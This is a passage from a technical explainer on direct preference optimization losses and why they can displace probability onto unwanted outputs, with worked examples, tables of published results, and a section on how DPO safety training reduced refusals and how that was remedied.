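| Share $p$ | Logistic: $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Hinge | Squared: $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.60 |
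| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 or more | 1 |

Even when raters are unanimous, the squared link stops at $z = 1$, which corresponds to IPO's target margin of $1/(2\tau)$. The hinge reaches its target for any majority, however narrow.

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so the labels for a pair are usually unanimous. Even with three labels, a response that raters prefer 80% of the time wins all three comparisons about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worry most about responses that appear once and happen to lose, since DPO would drive their probabilities to zero based on one judgment. They think classical RLHF is less prone to this because its separately trained reward model usually underfits, which keeps the reward gaps finite.

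A finite target can still remove nearly all of a behavior. Suppose the only pair is "G over C", the labels are unanimous, and training moves the two logits equally in opposite directions from the reference. With the squared link, C's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.035 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.000013 at $\beta = 0.1$. The developer can therefore control how much of C remains by choosing $\beta$, whereas DPO's minimum is at zero for every $\beta$.

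*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to a wider family of losses, described below. With one label per pair, each loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, regardless of the reference model. The paper adds that DPO models still resemble their reference model in practice because early stopping, weight decay and similar measures limit training.

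### Replacing the KL penalty

The KL divergence is one of many f-divergences that can serve as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. An f-divergence applies a function $f$, with $f(1) = 0$, to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each response and averages the result under the reference model. For KL, $f(u) = u \log u$. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) repeated the DPO derivation with other choices of $f$ and called the result f-DPO.

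At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity $r(y) - \beta f'(u(y))$ must therefore be the same for every response to a prompt. This common value cancels in the difference between two rewards, just as $Z(x)$ does for DPO, and leaves

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,f'(u_w) - f'(u_l)\,]\big)$$

The contrast function is now $f'(u)$, and its response weight is $u f''(u)$.

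This argument fails if the best policy gives some response a probability of zero. Training cannot take probability away from such a response, so the equality no longer has to hold for it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that when $f'$ has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. In that case, adding a tiny probability to a zero-probability response reduces the penalty at an infinite rate, which outweighs any finite loss of reward, so the best policy gives every response some probability. The proof doesn't assume that $f$ is convex, whereas Wang and colleagues did.

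The chi-squared divergence, with $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, fails this test because the slope of $f$ at zero is only −1. It would also suppress C and R more than any other penalty considered here. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under this penalty gives C and R a probability of exactly zero, as it does whenever their reward is at least $1.25\beta$ below the rest. A developer could reach this policy through reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, but the DPO derivation cannot turn the penalty into a pairwise loss.

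*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty. The resulting loss, χPO, has the contrast $u + \log u$. The next table compares the best policies under five penalties, with the same rewards as before and $\beta = 0.5$. The last row is for a loss by Pipano and colleagues.

| Penalty | Contrast $f'(u)$, up to a constant | Response weight | C | R | Reduction |
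|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | 1 | 0.0046 | 0.000023 | 44-fold |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | $\frac{1}{1+u}$ | 0.0021 | 0.000010 | 97-fold |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | $1/u$ | 0.041 | 0.00021 | 4.8-fold |
| χPO | $u + \log u$ | $1+u$ | 0.014 | 0.000072 | 14-fold |
| SquaredPO | $\frac{\log u}{u}$ | $\frac{1-\log u}{u}$ | 0.061 | 0.00031 | 3.3-fold |

Every penalty reduces C and R by the same factor, because $f$ depends only on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The order of the rows is less informative, because the same $\beta$ makes some penalties stricter than others. If $\beta$ is adjusted so that all five are equally strict near the reference model, Jensen–Shannon reduces C and R 12-fold, and χPO reduces them about 680-fold.

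No adjustment of this kind removes the difference in how the penalties behave at low probabilities. Making a response a thousand times less probable takes a reward gap of about $7\beta$ under KL, about $1{,}000\beta$ under forward KL and about $6{,}900\beta$ under SquaredPO. A penalty that rises steeply as a response becomes less probable protects both good and bad responses from disappearing.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic HH. The model matched the preference labels 67.2% of the time with KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. Forward KL gave the most varied answers and KL the least. They describe this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity.

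### Limiting what can replace the behavior

The chi-squared part of χPO mainly affects responses that gain probability. If rewards span a range of $R_{\max}$, the best policy under KL can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues show that χPO lowers this limit to about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ but leaves the limit on how far a response's probability can fall roughly the same.

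This matters when the learned reward is wrong about a rare output. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reward model mistakenly scores R 4 points higher than every other output. R then rises from 0.1% of answers to 75% under the KL penalty, but only to 0.7% under χPO. Such errors are hard to detect because preference data contain few examples of rare outputs. Under the KL penalty, a single one can replace a suppressed behavior with a worse one.

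Huang and colleagues use this to bound the number of preference pairs needed for training. They measure how well the reference model's samples cover a policy by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under that policy, where a larger average means poorer coverage. The number of pairs χPO needs to match a given good policy grows with that policy's average, whereas the number DPO needs grows with the largest average among all the policies the model could represent. The bound assumes bounded rewards and Bradley–Terry preferences, and it loosens exponentially as the reward range grows.

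The guarantee also holds if the KL part has a smaller weight, giving the contrast $u + \gamma \log u$ for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the best policy in the original example gives C a probability below one in a trillion. This is close to the complete removal that the pure chi-squared penalty produces, and the loss still meets the condition that every response stays possible.

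### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to keep chosen responses from losing probability during training. They begin by noting that the f-DPO loss also follows from a weaker RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only responses that appear in the preference data. This is unwelcome because that objective doesn't penalize moving probability to unseen responses.

Their lemma applies when some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every seen one and $f$ is minimized at a single ratio $c \le 1$. The best policy for the weaker objective then gives each seen response at most $c$ times its reference probability. For KL, $u \log u$ is lowest at $u = 1/e$, so every seen response, chosen or rejected, falls to 37% of its reference probability or less. For χPO the limit is 57%. The assumption about rewards is mild because a prompt has so many unseen responses, but the lemma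 is about the optimum of the weaker objective, and a model trained with DPO may not reach that optimum.

SquaredPO uses $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, which is lowest at $u = 1$, so the lemma allows seen responses to keep their full reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that $f$ must have its minimum at $u \geq 1$ to prevent these probabilities from falling, but they don't prove that this condition is sufficient. Because the slope is $f'(u) = (\log u)/u$, SquaredPO is equivalent to DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/u$ for each response, and the effective $\beta$ increases as a response loses probability.

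The slope peaks at $u = e$ and declines beyond that point, where the response weight becomes negative. Once a rejected response is more than about 2.7 times as probable as it is under the reference model, its own term in the loss pushes its probability further up. A 100-token response reaches this point when its log-probability rises by an average of only 0.01 per token.

For the main test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, with $\beta = 0.01$ for every loss. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. The table shows win rates in percent.

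| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

After one epoch, models trained with the three losses scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. With longer training, DPO got much worse but SquaredPO did not. Chosen responses also lost less probability under SquaredPO.

Using the same $\beta$ for both methods probably explains part of the gap. If the rejected response's total log-probability falls by 5 and the chosen one's doesn't change, SquaredPO has a scaled margin of 7.4, where the logistic slope is almost zero. DPO needs a fall of 742 to reach the same margin. SquaredPO's gradient therefore became negligible far earlier, and a DPO run with a higher $\beta$ might have been more stable too. SquaredPO's win rate also never exceeded 51%, so its summaries were about as good as those of the model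 it started from.

### Many policies with the same loss

Two different objectives can produce the same loss because a pair constrains only the relation between its two responses. Suppose the dataset only compares G with C, raters prefer G 88% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin is 4, which makes G 191 times as probable as C. All three policies below have this margin.

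| Response | RLHF optimum | Optimum of the weaker objective | A third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.872 | 0.258 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.0046 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| N | 0.123 | 0.741 | 0.099 |
| R | 0.000023 | 0 | 0.599 |

The third policy almost never gives the bad answer C, but it gives the bad answer R 60% of the time. Its DPO loss is as low as that of the other two policies. The data limit the probability of C to about 0.005, because the probability of G cannot exceed 1, but they don't limit the probability of R.

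Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note the same problem for IPO. They prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum if the pairs can include every response the policy can give, and show that with three possible responses it has infinitely many minima if one never appears in the pairs. Changing the contrast function doesn't help, because each pair still provides one condition for two probabilities. More pairs would help if they linked all the responses, but a real prompt has practically unlimited possible responses and often only one pair.

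Which minimum a model reaches therefore depends on where it starts and how training changes it. In a single softmax, gradient descent on "G over C" leaves the ratio of N to R unchanged, so it could not produce the third policy. A real network has shared parameters, so the same training can change that ratio and could produce the third policy.

### PRO

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination and trace it to a missing part of the DPO loss. The logistic loss for one pair splits exactly into two terms:

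$$-\log \sigma(z) = -\frac{z}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(z) - \log \sigma(-z)\big]$$

The first term rewards a larger margin and depends on which response was chosen. The second penalizes any nonzero margin and stays the same if the labels are swapped. A developer could therefore compute the second term for any two responses, including ones no rater has seen, but standard DPO computes it only for the labeled pair. Guo and colleagues show that applying it to all responses determines their absolute probabilities. The ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is then the same for all unseen responses, higher for preferred ones, and lower for rejected ones.

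Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the PRO method groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the labeled responses, which takes almost no compute to calculate. One version of PRO for pairs is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons, in which each labeled response ties with the hyper response. These ties give the loss a finite minimum even when raters are unanimous. For the pair "G over C", with $\beta = 0.5$ and half the sampling weight on the labeled responses, the probability of C settles at about 0.032, compared with zero under DPO.

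PRO fixes the total probability of the unseen responses but not how it is divided among them. In the four-response example, R's probability could still rise as N's falls. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because unseen responses mostly start out very improbable and their total cannot grow freely. In real text, however, the unseen responses together have nearly all of the probability, since any single long response has almost none. Fixing their total therefore does little to limit an unwanted behavior that never appears in the pairs.

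In tests on Mistral 7B, the pairwise version of PRO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, it scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2. In another experiment, Pythia 6.9B was trained on single responses marked as desired or undesired, with 99% of the desired ones removed so that nearly all the examples were bad. With a low weight on the label-free term, the model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won 5.6% of comparisons. With a weight seven times as high, it won 57.2%, more than the 53.4% it reached with the full dataset.

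### Should the same factor apply to every prompt?

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, object to how these losses use the reference model. For example, if two prompts each have two responses, A and B, raters might prefer A 80% of the time on both. If the reference model already gives A 80% of the time on the first prompt but only 20% on the second, DPO still multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, $4^{1/\beta}$, on both.

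| | First prompt: A | Second prompt: A |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 94% | 50% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 98% | 80% |

No value of $\beta$ gives 80% on both. The same conflict provably affects every loss built from a contrast function of $u$ and a link with a single minimum, which includes IPO and f-DPO. Early stopping and other limits on training also break the exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF, so that equivalence is a weak reason to prefer DPO. TYPO, a proposed alternative, does not rely on the equivalence.

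Hu and colleagues later proposed two losses under the name EXPO. One combines a logistic loss on the preference pairs, computed without a reference model, with a term that needs no preference labels and raises the log-probability of text sampled from the reference model. The other compares $P_\theta = \pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, the chosen response's share of the pair's probability, with a weighted average:

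$$L = \big(P_\theta - [\lambda P_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, both EXPO losses lead to a policy that gives responses in proportion to raters' preferences, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the best response. In dialogue tests with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and it preferred EXPO's answers more often than DPO's or IPO's.

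Whether proportionality is a good goal depends on what B is. If A and B are two acceptable styles, an 80/20 split may be right, but if B is an insult, DPO's overshoot on the first prompt is an improvement. In the four-response example, a proportional policy would give C and R about 6% each, making the rare bad output 60 times more common. A larger $\lambda$ prevents this by keeping the policy closer to the reference, but it also limits suppression. With unanimous labels, the second EXPO loss reduces the rejected response's share of the pair to $\lambda$ times its reference value, so one fifth of the reference share remains at $\lambda = 0.2$, the setting Hu and colleagues used on AlpacaEval 2.

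## Why can the preferred response lose probability too?

In the four-response example, where every response has its own logit, a DPO step on one pair always raises the probability of the chosen response. Its log-probability rises at a rate proportional to $1 - p_w + p_l$, which can't be negative.

In real models, the chosen response often becomes less probable instead, even as the margin keeps growing. This is called likelihood displacement. It matters for suppression because the lost probability has to go to other outputs, which may be worse. The cause must be something the example omits: parameters shared between responses, other pairs in the dataset, or responses longer than one token.

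### When both responses move together

Yuan and colleagues call the general mechanism gradient entanglement. The two responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that pushes one of them also moves the other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small DPO step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta w\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta w\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

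The margin grows by $\eta w \lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The individual changes depend on how large the inner product is compared with the two squared norms.

| Inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| below both squared norms | rises | falls |
| between $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | falls | falls, by more |
| between $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | rises, by more | rises |

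With independent logits, only the first row is possible. Yuan and colleagues observed the other two when they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts. Both log-probabilities fell in a run with Llama-3 8B and rose overall in a run with Mistral 7B. The Mistral result is more worrying for anyone trying to remove a behavior, because the rejected response becomes more likely even as the loss improves.

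A single run can also move from one row to another. Jian and colleagues tracked the gradients while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO. The chosen log-probability rose slowly, then declined as the bracketed term for the chosen response changed from positive to negative.

### Other pairs and long responses

Other pairs can lower a chosen response's probability even if its own pair raises it. Suppose three prompts each have the response probabilities from the four-response example, and training on any of them moves the logits of all three equally. One prompt has the pair "N over R" and the other two have "G over C". With equal pair weights, the "N over R" pair raises N's log-probability at a rate of 0.90. Each "G over C" pair lowers it at a rate of 0.50, because G gains more probability than C loses. N's probability therefore falls, although no pair ranks N below another response.

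In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. Training on a preference pair from another prompt can lower the probability of the current prompt's chosen token, even if the pair doesn't contain that token. For this to happen, the pair's chosen token must be more probable than its rejected token after the current prompt. The two prompts must also have similar internal representations, which was true of every pair of prompts in one dataset they checked.

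Training on a single pair doesn't necessarily cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested one training step on one pair of responses written by ChatGPT-4o. The step made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it barely affected an unrelated response. It also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may contribute to displacement.

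In long responses, the preferred response can lose probability because of words it shares with the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues analyze pairs that differ in one word, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel, and the word "positive" gains probability. For each shared word that comes later, training raises its probability after "positive" and lowers it after "negative", although the two contexts are very similar. If the model was already more certain of these words after "positive", the downward push is stronger, so they can lose probability even in the preferred response.

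The effect on each shared word can be small. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", with only one alternative. Its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.02, in units of $\eta w$. The log-probability of "positive" rises by 1 in the same units if "positive" and "negative" started out equally likely, so about 50 shared words of this kind would cancel the gain.

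Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when the label was a single token, lost some with the label "Positive sentiment", and lost more with a longer shared ending. In both of the longer cases, however, the measured gradients still met the condition for the chosen response to gain probability. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their approximation, which covers only small steps, was too loose in those cases. The inner product thus predicted which label would cause the larger loss, but not when the chosen response would start to lose probability.

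Probability can also fall very unevenly across the tokens in a response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Its regularization term, which acts on low-likelihood tokens, kept the chosen responses at about their original likelihood during DPO training.

### How probability moves to an opposite answer

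None of this explains why the lost probability sometimes goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W \cdot h$.

If $h$ is fixed and training changes only the unembeddings, a chosen one-token response can't lose probability from training on its own pair. Lowering the probability of a rejected output can shift probability to the model's most likely output, but in this setting the direct upward effect on the chosen response outweighs that shift. The chosen response can lose probability once $h$ changes too. Training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive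 dot product with that direction.

Suppose a model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the unembeddings of these tokens differ only in one coordinate, which runs from denial to agreement. The table shows one step that changes only $h$.

| Token | Coordinate | Logit change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −0.1 | 0.600 | 0.568 |
| Never | −2 | −0.2 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Yes | +1 | +0.1 | 0.300 | 0.347 |

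"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.1, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. In a full update, the unembeddings also change and push the probability of "No" back up. Whether "No" ends up less likely depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to answer with suitable single words. Then they ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with one preference pair, repeated this for up to ten prompts, and did the same with IPO. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

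| Model | Pair | DPO | IPO | Other meanings that gained under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.06 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 | none |
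| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 | Maybe, No, Never |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 did not change the model's answer. The probability of "Yes" first rose by 0.53 in five steps and fell only later. By step 100, the probability had moved to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space.

The shifts to an opposite meaning were brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on lowercase "no". This recovery may not help much in ordinary training, which often uses each pair only once or a few times.

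The preferred response's probability usually fell less with IPO, but IPO's learning rate was ten times lower because higher rates made training unstable, so the smaller falls can't be attributed to the squared link. For a single pair, the link only scales the update, so it can't turn a fall into a rise while the pair is short of its target margin.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, similar hidden embeddings matter as well as similar unembeddings. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

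$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Like the condition for gradient entanglement, this score compares an inner product with a squared norm. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The score simplifies the exact result by giving every pair of tokens the same positive coefficient, although only about 69% of the true coefficients were positive in the models examined.

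They ranked pairs from two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs at different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, while in low-scoring groups the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the loss.

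The CHES score also depends on length. If every token had the same hidden embedding, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected response was longer. Real embeddings are similar enough for length to matter, with more than 99% of the inner products positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Dividing each sum by the response's length removes most of this bias.

*ECHO* (2026) also points to hidden embeddings. It studies vocabulary collapse in preference training across 17 model lineages and attributes the collapse to an offset that the embeddings come to share. A pairwise loss does little to prevent such a shift, because lowering both responses' log-probabilities equally does not change the margin between them.

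### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Safety training provides the clearest case of displacement replacing a good behavior with a bad one. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. A judge model marked refusals as better than answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a separate ranking model chose between them.

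After DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused less on held-out prompts. In one case, Llama had politely refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model which refusal to prefer, but not whether to refuse. Because the two refusals are so similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one, and that probability shifts to answers that comply. Training only on pairs of compliant answers did the same damage.

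The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability under each of three remedies. The first added a supervised term on the chosen response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, about 18 of 370. The third replaced the pairs with human-labeled ones, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer from a range of models.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
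|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, which must have gone mostly to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, and a rise does not show that the behavior has improved as much as it could. Developers need to measure the behavior itself, which in this case is the refusal rate.

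Filtering discards 95% of the data here, and keeping more than 15% brought the problem back. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, applies an ordinary preference loss only to clearly distinct pairs. For pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, it tries small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. In tests on models from five families, ComPO had better win rates than existing direct methods, and the changes in likelihood were consistent with less displacement.

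### What the form of the loss can change

Even with the same data, a loss can affect displacement through its response weights. Let $\rho = a_w/a_l$ be the chosen response's weight divided by the rejected one's, $k$ the ratio $\lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When $c$ is positive, the general conditions of Yuan and colleagues amount to a range:

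$$c\,k \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \frac{k}{c}$$

The lower limit of the range is the condition already given for AlphaPO. Within the range, the probability of the chosen response rises and that of the rejected response falls. Below the range both probabilities fall, and above it both rise.

For example, if the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and their cosine is 0.8, the range is 1.6 to 2.5. DPO has a ratio of 1, so both responses lose probability. A ratio of 2 would raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, and a ratio of 3 would raise both. For more similar responses, with a cosine of 0.99, the range is only 1.98 to 2.02. The loss sets $\rho$, but $c$ and $k$ depend on the model and vary from pair to pair, so no fixed ratio suits a whole dataset of similar responses.

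Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own norm. This sets $\rho$ equal to $k$, a value that is always inside the range. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) builds on their analysis with a testable condition, called the disentanglement band, for suppressing the rejected response while preserving the chosen one.

SimPO's length normalization gives a ratio of $|y_l|/|y_w|$. This ratio would match $k$ if gradient norms grew in proportion to length, so the normalization helps most when one response is much longer than the other. But in a comparison of nine losses on Mistral 7B, SimPO still lowered the average log-probability per token of both responses.

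### Anchoring the chosen response

Many developers add a term that pulls the chosen response up directly. A supervised term with coefficient $\lambda$ changes the ratio of the total weights to

$$\rho = \frac{w\,a_w + \lambda}{w\,a_l}$$

The pair weight $w$ shrinks as the margin grows, but $\lambda$ stays fixed. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the ratio starts at 3 and reaches about 9 when the scaled margin is 2. As training goes on, the chosen response becomes less likely to lose probability, but the rejected response becomes more likely to gain probability along with it. This is consistent with ORPO's failure to lower the probability of rejected responses when its preference term had a small weight.

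DPOP, a variant of DPO that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the extra pull only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

While the chosen response's probability stays above its reference value, the loss is identical to DPO's. Below that value, the weight on the chosen response increases by a constant, and the smaller margin also increases the weight on the pair. The extra weight disappears once the chosen response's probability recovers, so it interferes less with lowering the rejected response's probability than a permanent supervised term does.

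In the comparison on Mistral 7B, DPOP and the three losses with a supervised term consistently raised the probability of the chosen response. SPPO, which has a separate squared target for each response, raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. SquaredPO instead protects the chosen response's probability through its contrast function.

Newer designs treat the two responses differently in other ways. *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints to counteract displacement in models that process both images and text. *SLIME* (2026) combines a term that raises the probability of the chosen response with one that keeps the tokens of the rejected response above a baseline probability. This floor may preserve fluent language that both responses share, but it is poorly suited to eliminating a behavior.

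An anchor also constrains only the responses it is applied to. When Jian and colleagues trained a model on correct and incorrect answers to "11 × 12", the correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as an anchor is meant to ensure. But the starting model's most likely output, which they had deliberately left out of the pairs, also gained probability.

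## What happens when training keeps pushing down an output that is already rare?

An output can gain probability without appearing in any preference pair, as the most likely answer to "11 × 12" did. The softmax alone can cause this, and the effect is strongest when training pushes down an output that the model almost never gives.

### One step against a rare output

Suppose a training step lowers $\log p_R$ in the four-response example and does nothing else. With step size $\eta$, the logits change by

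$$\Delta z_R = -\eta\,(1-p_R), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k \quad \text{for every other output } k$$

R's logit falls, and every other output's logit rises in proportion to that output's probability. At $\eta = 5$, G's logit rises by 3.5, C's by 1.0 and N's by 0.5.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.700 | 0.970 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.023 |
| N | 0.099 | 0.007 |
| R | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |

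R's probability was only 0.001 before the step, so nearly all of G's gain comes from C and N, which the step did not target. Five steps of size 1 raise G even further, to 0.99, so the large step size is not the cause. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this shift of probability to G the squeezing effect.

The result looks good here because the most likely output happens to be a good one. Suppose instead that the bad answer C starts at a probability of 0.70 and the good answer G at 0.20. The same step against R then raises C to 0.97 and lowers G to 0.023. In a million answers, R now appears less than once on average, down from 1,000 times, but C appears 970,000 times, up from 700,000.

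For a small step, a simple rule determines which outputs gain. When training lowers output $y$, the log-probability of any other output $k$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \eta\,(p_k - T), \qquad T = \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

Only outputs with a probability above $T$ gain. In the original example, $T$ is 0.54 when training lowers R, so only G gains. When training lowers C, $T$ is 0.34 and G is still the only output that gains, although N loses less than when training lowers R. When training lowers G, $T$ is −0.16 and all three other outputs gain. Suppressing the most common behavior therefore spreads its probability across the others, while suppressing a rare behavior concentrates probability on the most common one.

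Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for a softmax classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer. The output that training pushes down always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. They also ran single training steps on a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the others. When they lowered the top class of a distribution with several peaks, the other peaks gained. But when they instead lowered a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained and every other class fell, including the other peaks.

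### Why the two pushes in a pair don't cancel

A preference pair also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses are single tokens, then under the log contrast this cancels the side effects that pushing down the rejected response has on other tokens. For "N over R", lowering R raises G's logit by 0.70 per unit of step size, and raising N lowers it by the same amount. A step of size 5 raises N's probability from 0.099 to 0.94, and G's probability falls.

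In longer responses, the side effects stop cancelling once the responses diverge, because later tokens follow different prefixes. At each rejected token after that point, the alternatives receive a total upward push of $w(1-p)$, and the most likely alternative gets the largest share.

This would matter little if it affected only text that follows the rejected words. In a real network, an update for one context also changes the logits in similar contexts. Take a third context with the same probabilities as the other two. Let it receive a fraction $a$ of the logit changes made after the chosen words and a fraction $b$ of those made after the rejected words. The net push on an output $k$ outside the pair is then

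$$w\,(b-a)\,p_k$$

If the third context resembles the rejected response's contexts more than the chosen response's, its most likely output gains probability. If it resembles the chosen response's contexts more, its output distribution flattens. The similarity of two contexts depends on their hidden embeddings, as with likelihood displacement.

The balance tends to shift towards squeezing as training goes on. The upward push on a chosen token is $w(1-p)$, so it shrinks to $0.1w$ when the token's probability $p$ reaches 0.9. Lowering a rejected token's probability to 0.01 raises the downward push on it to $0.99w$. Only a fall in the pair weight $w$ restrains the downward push, and $w$ applies equally to both responses. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push, and they leave its interaction with the upward push to later work.

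### Where the probability goes in language models

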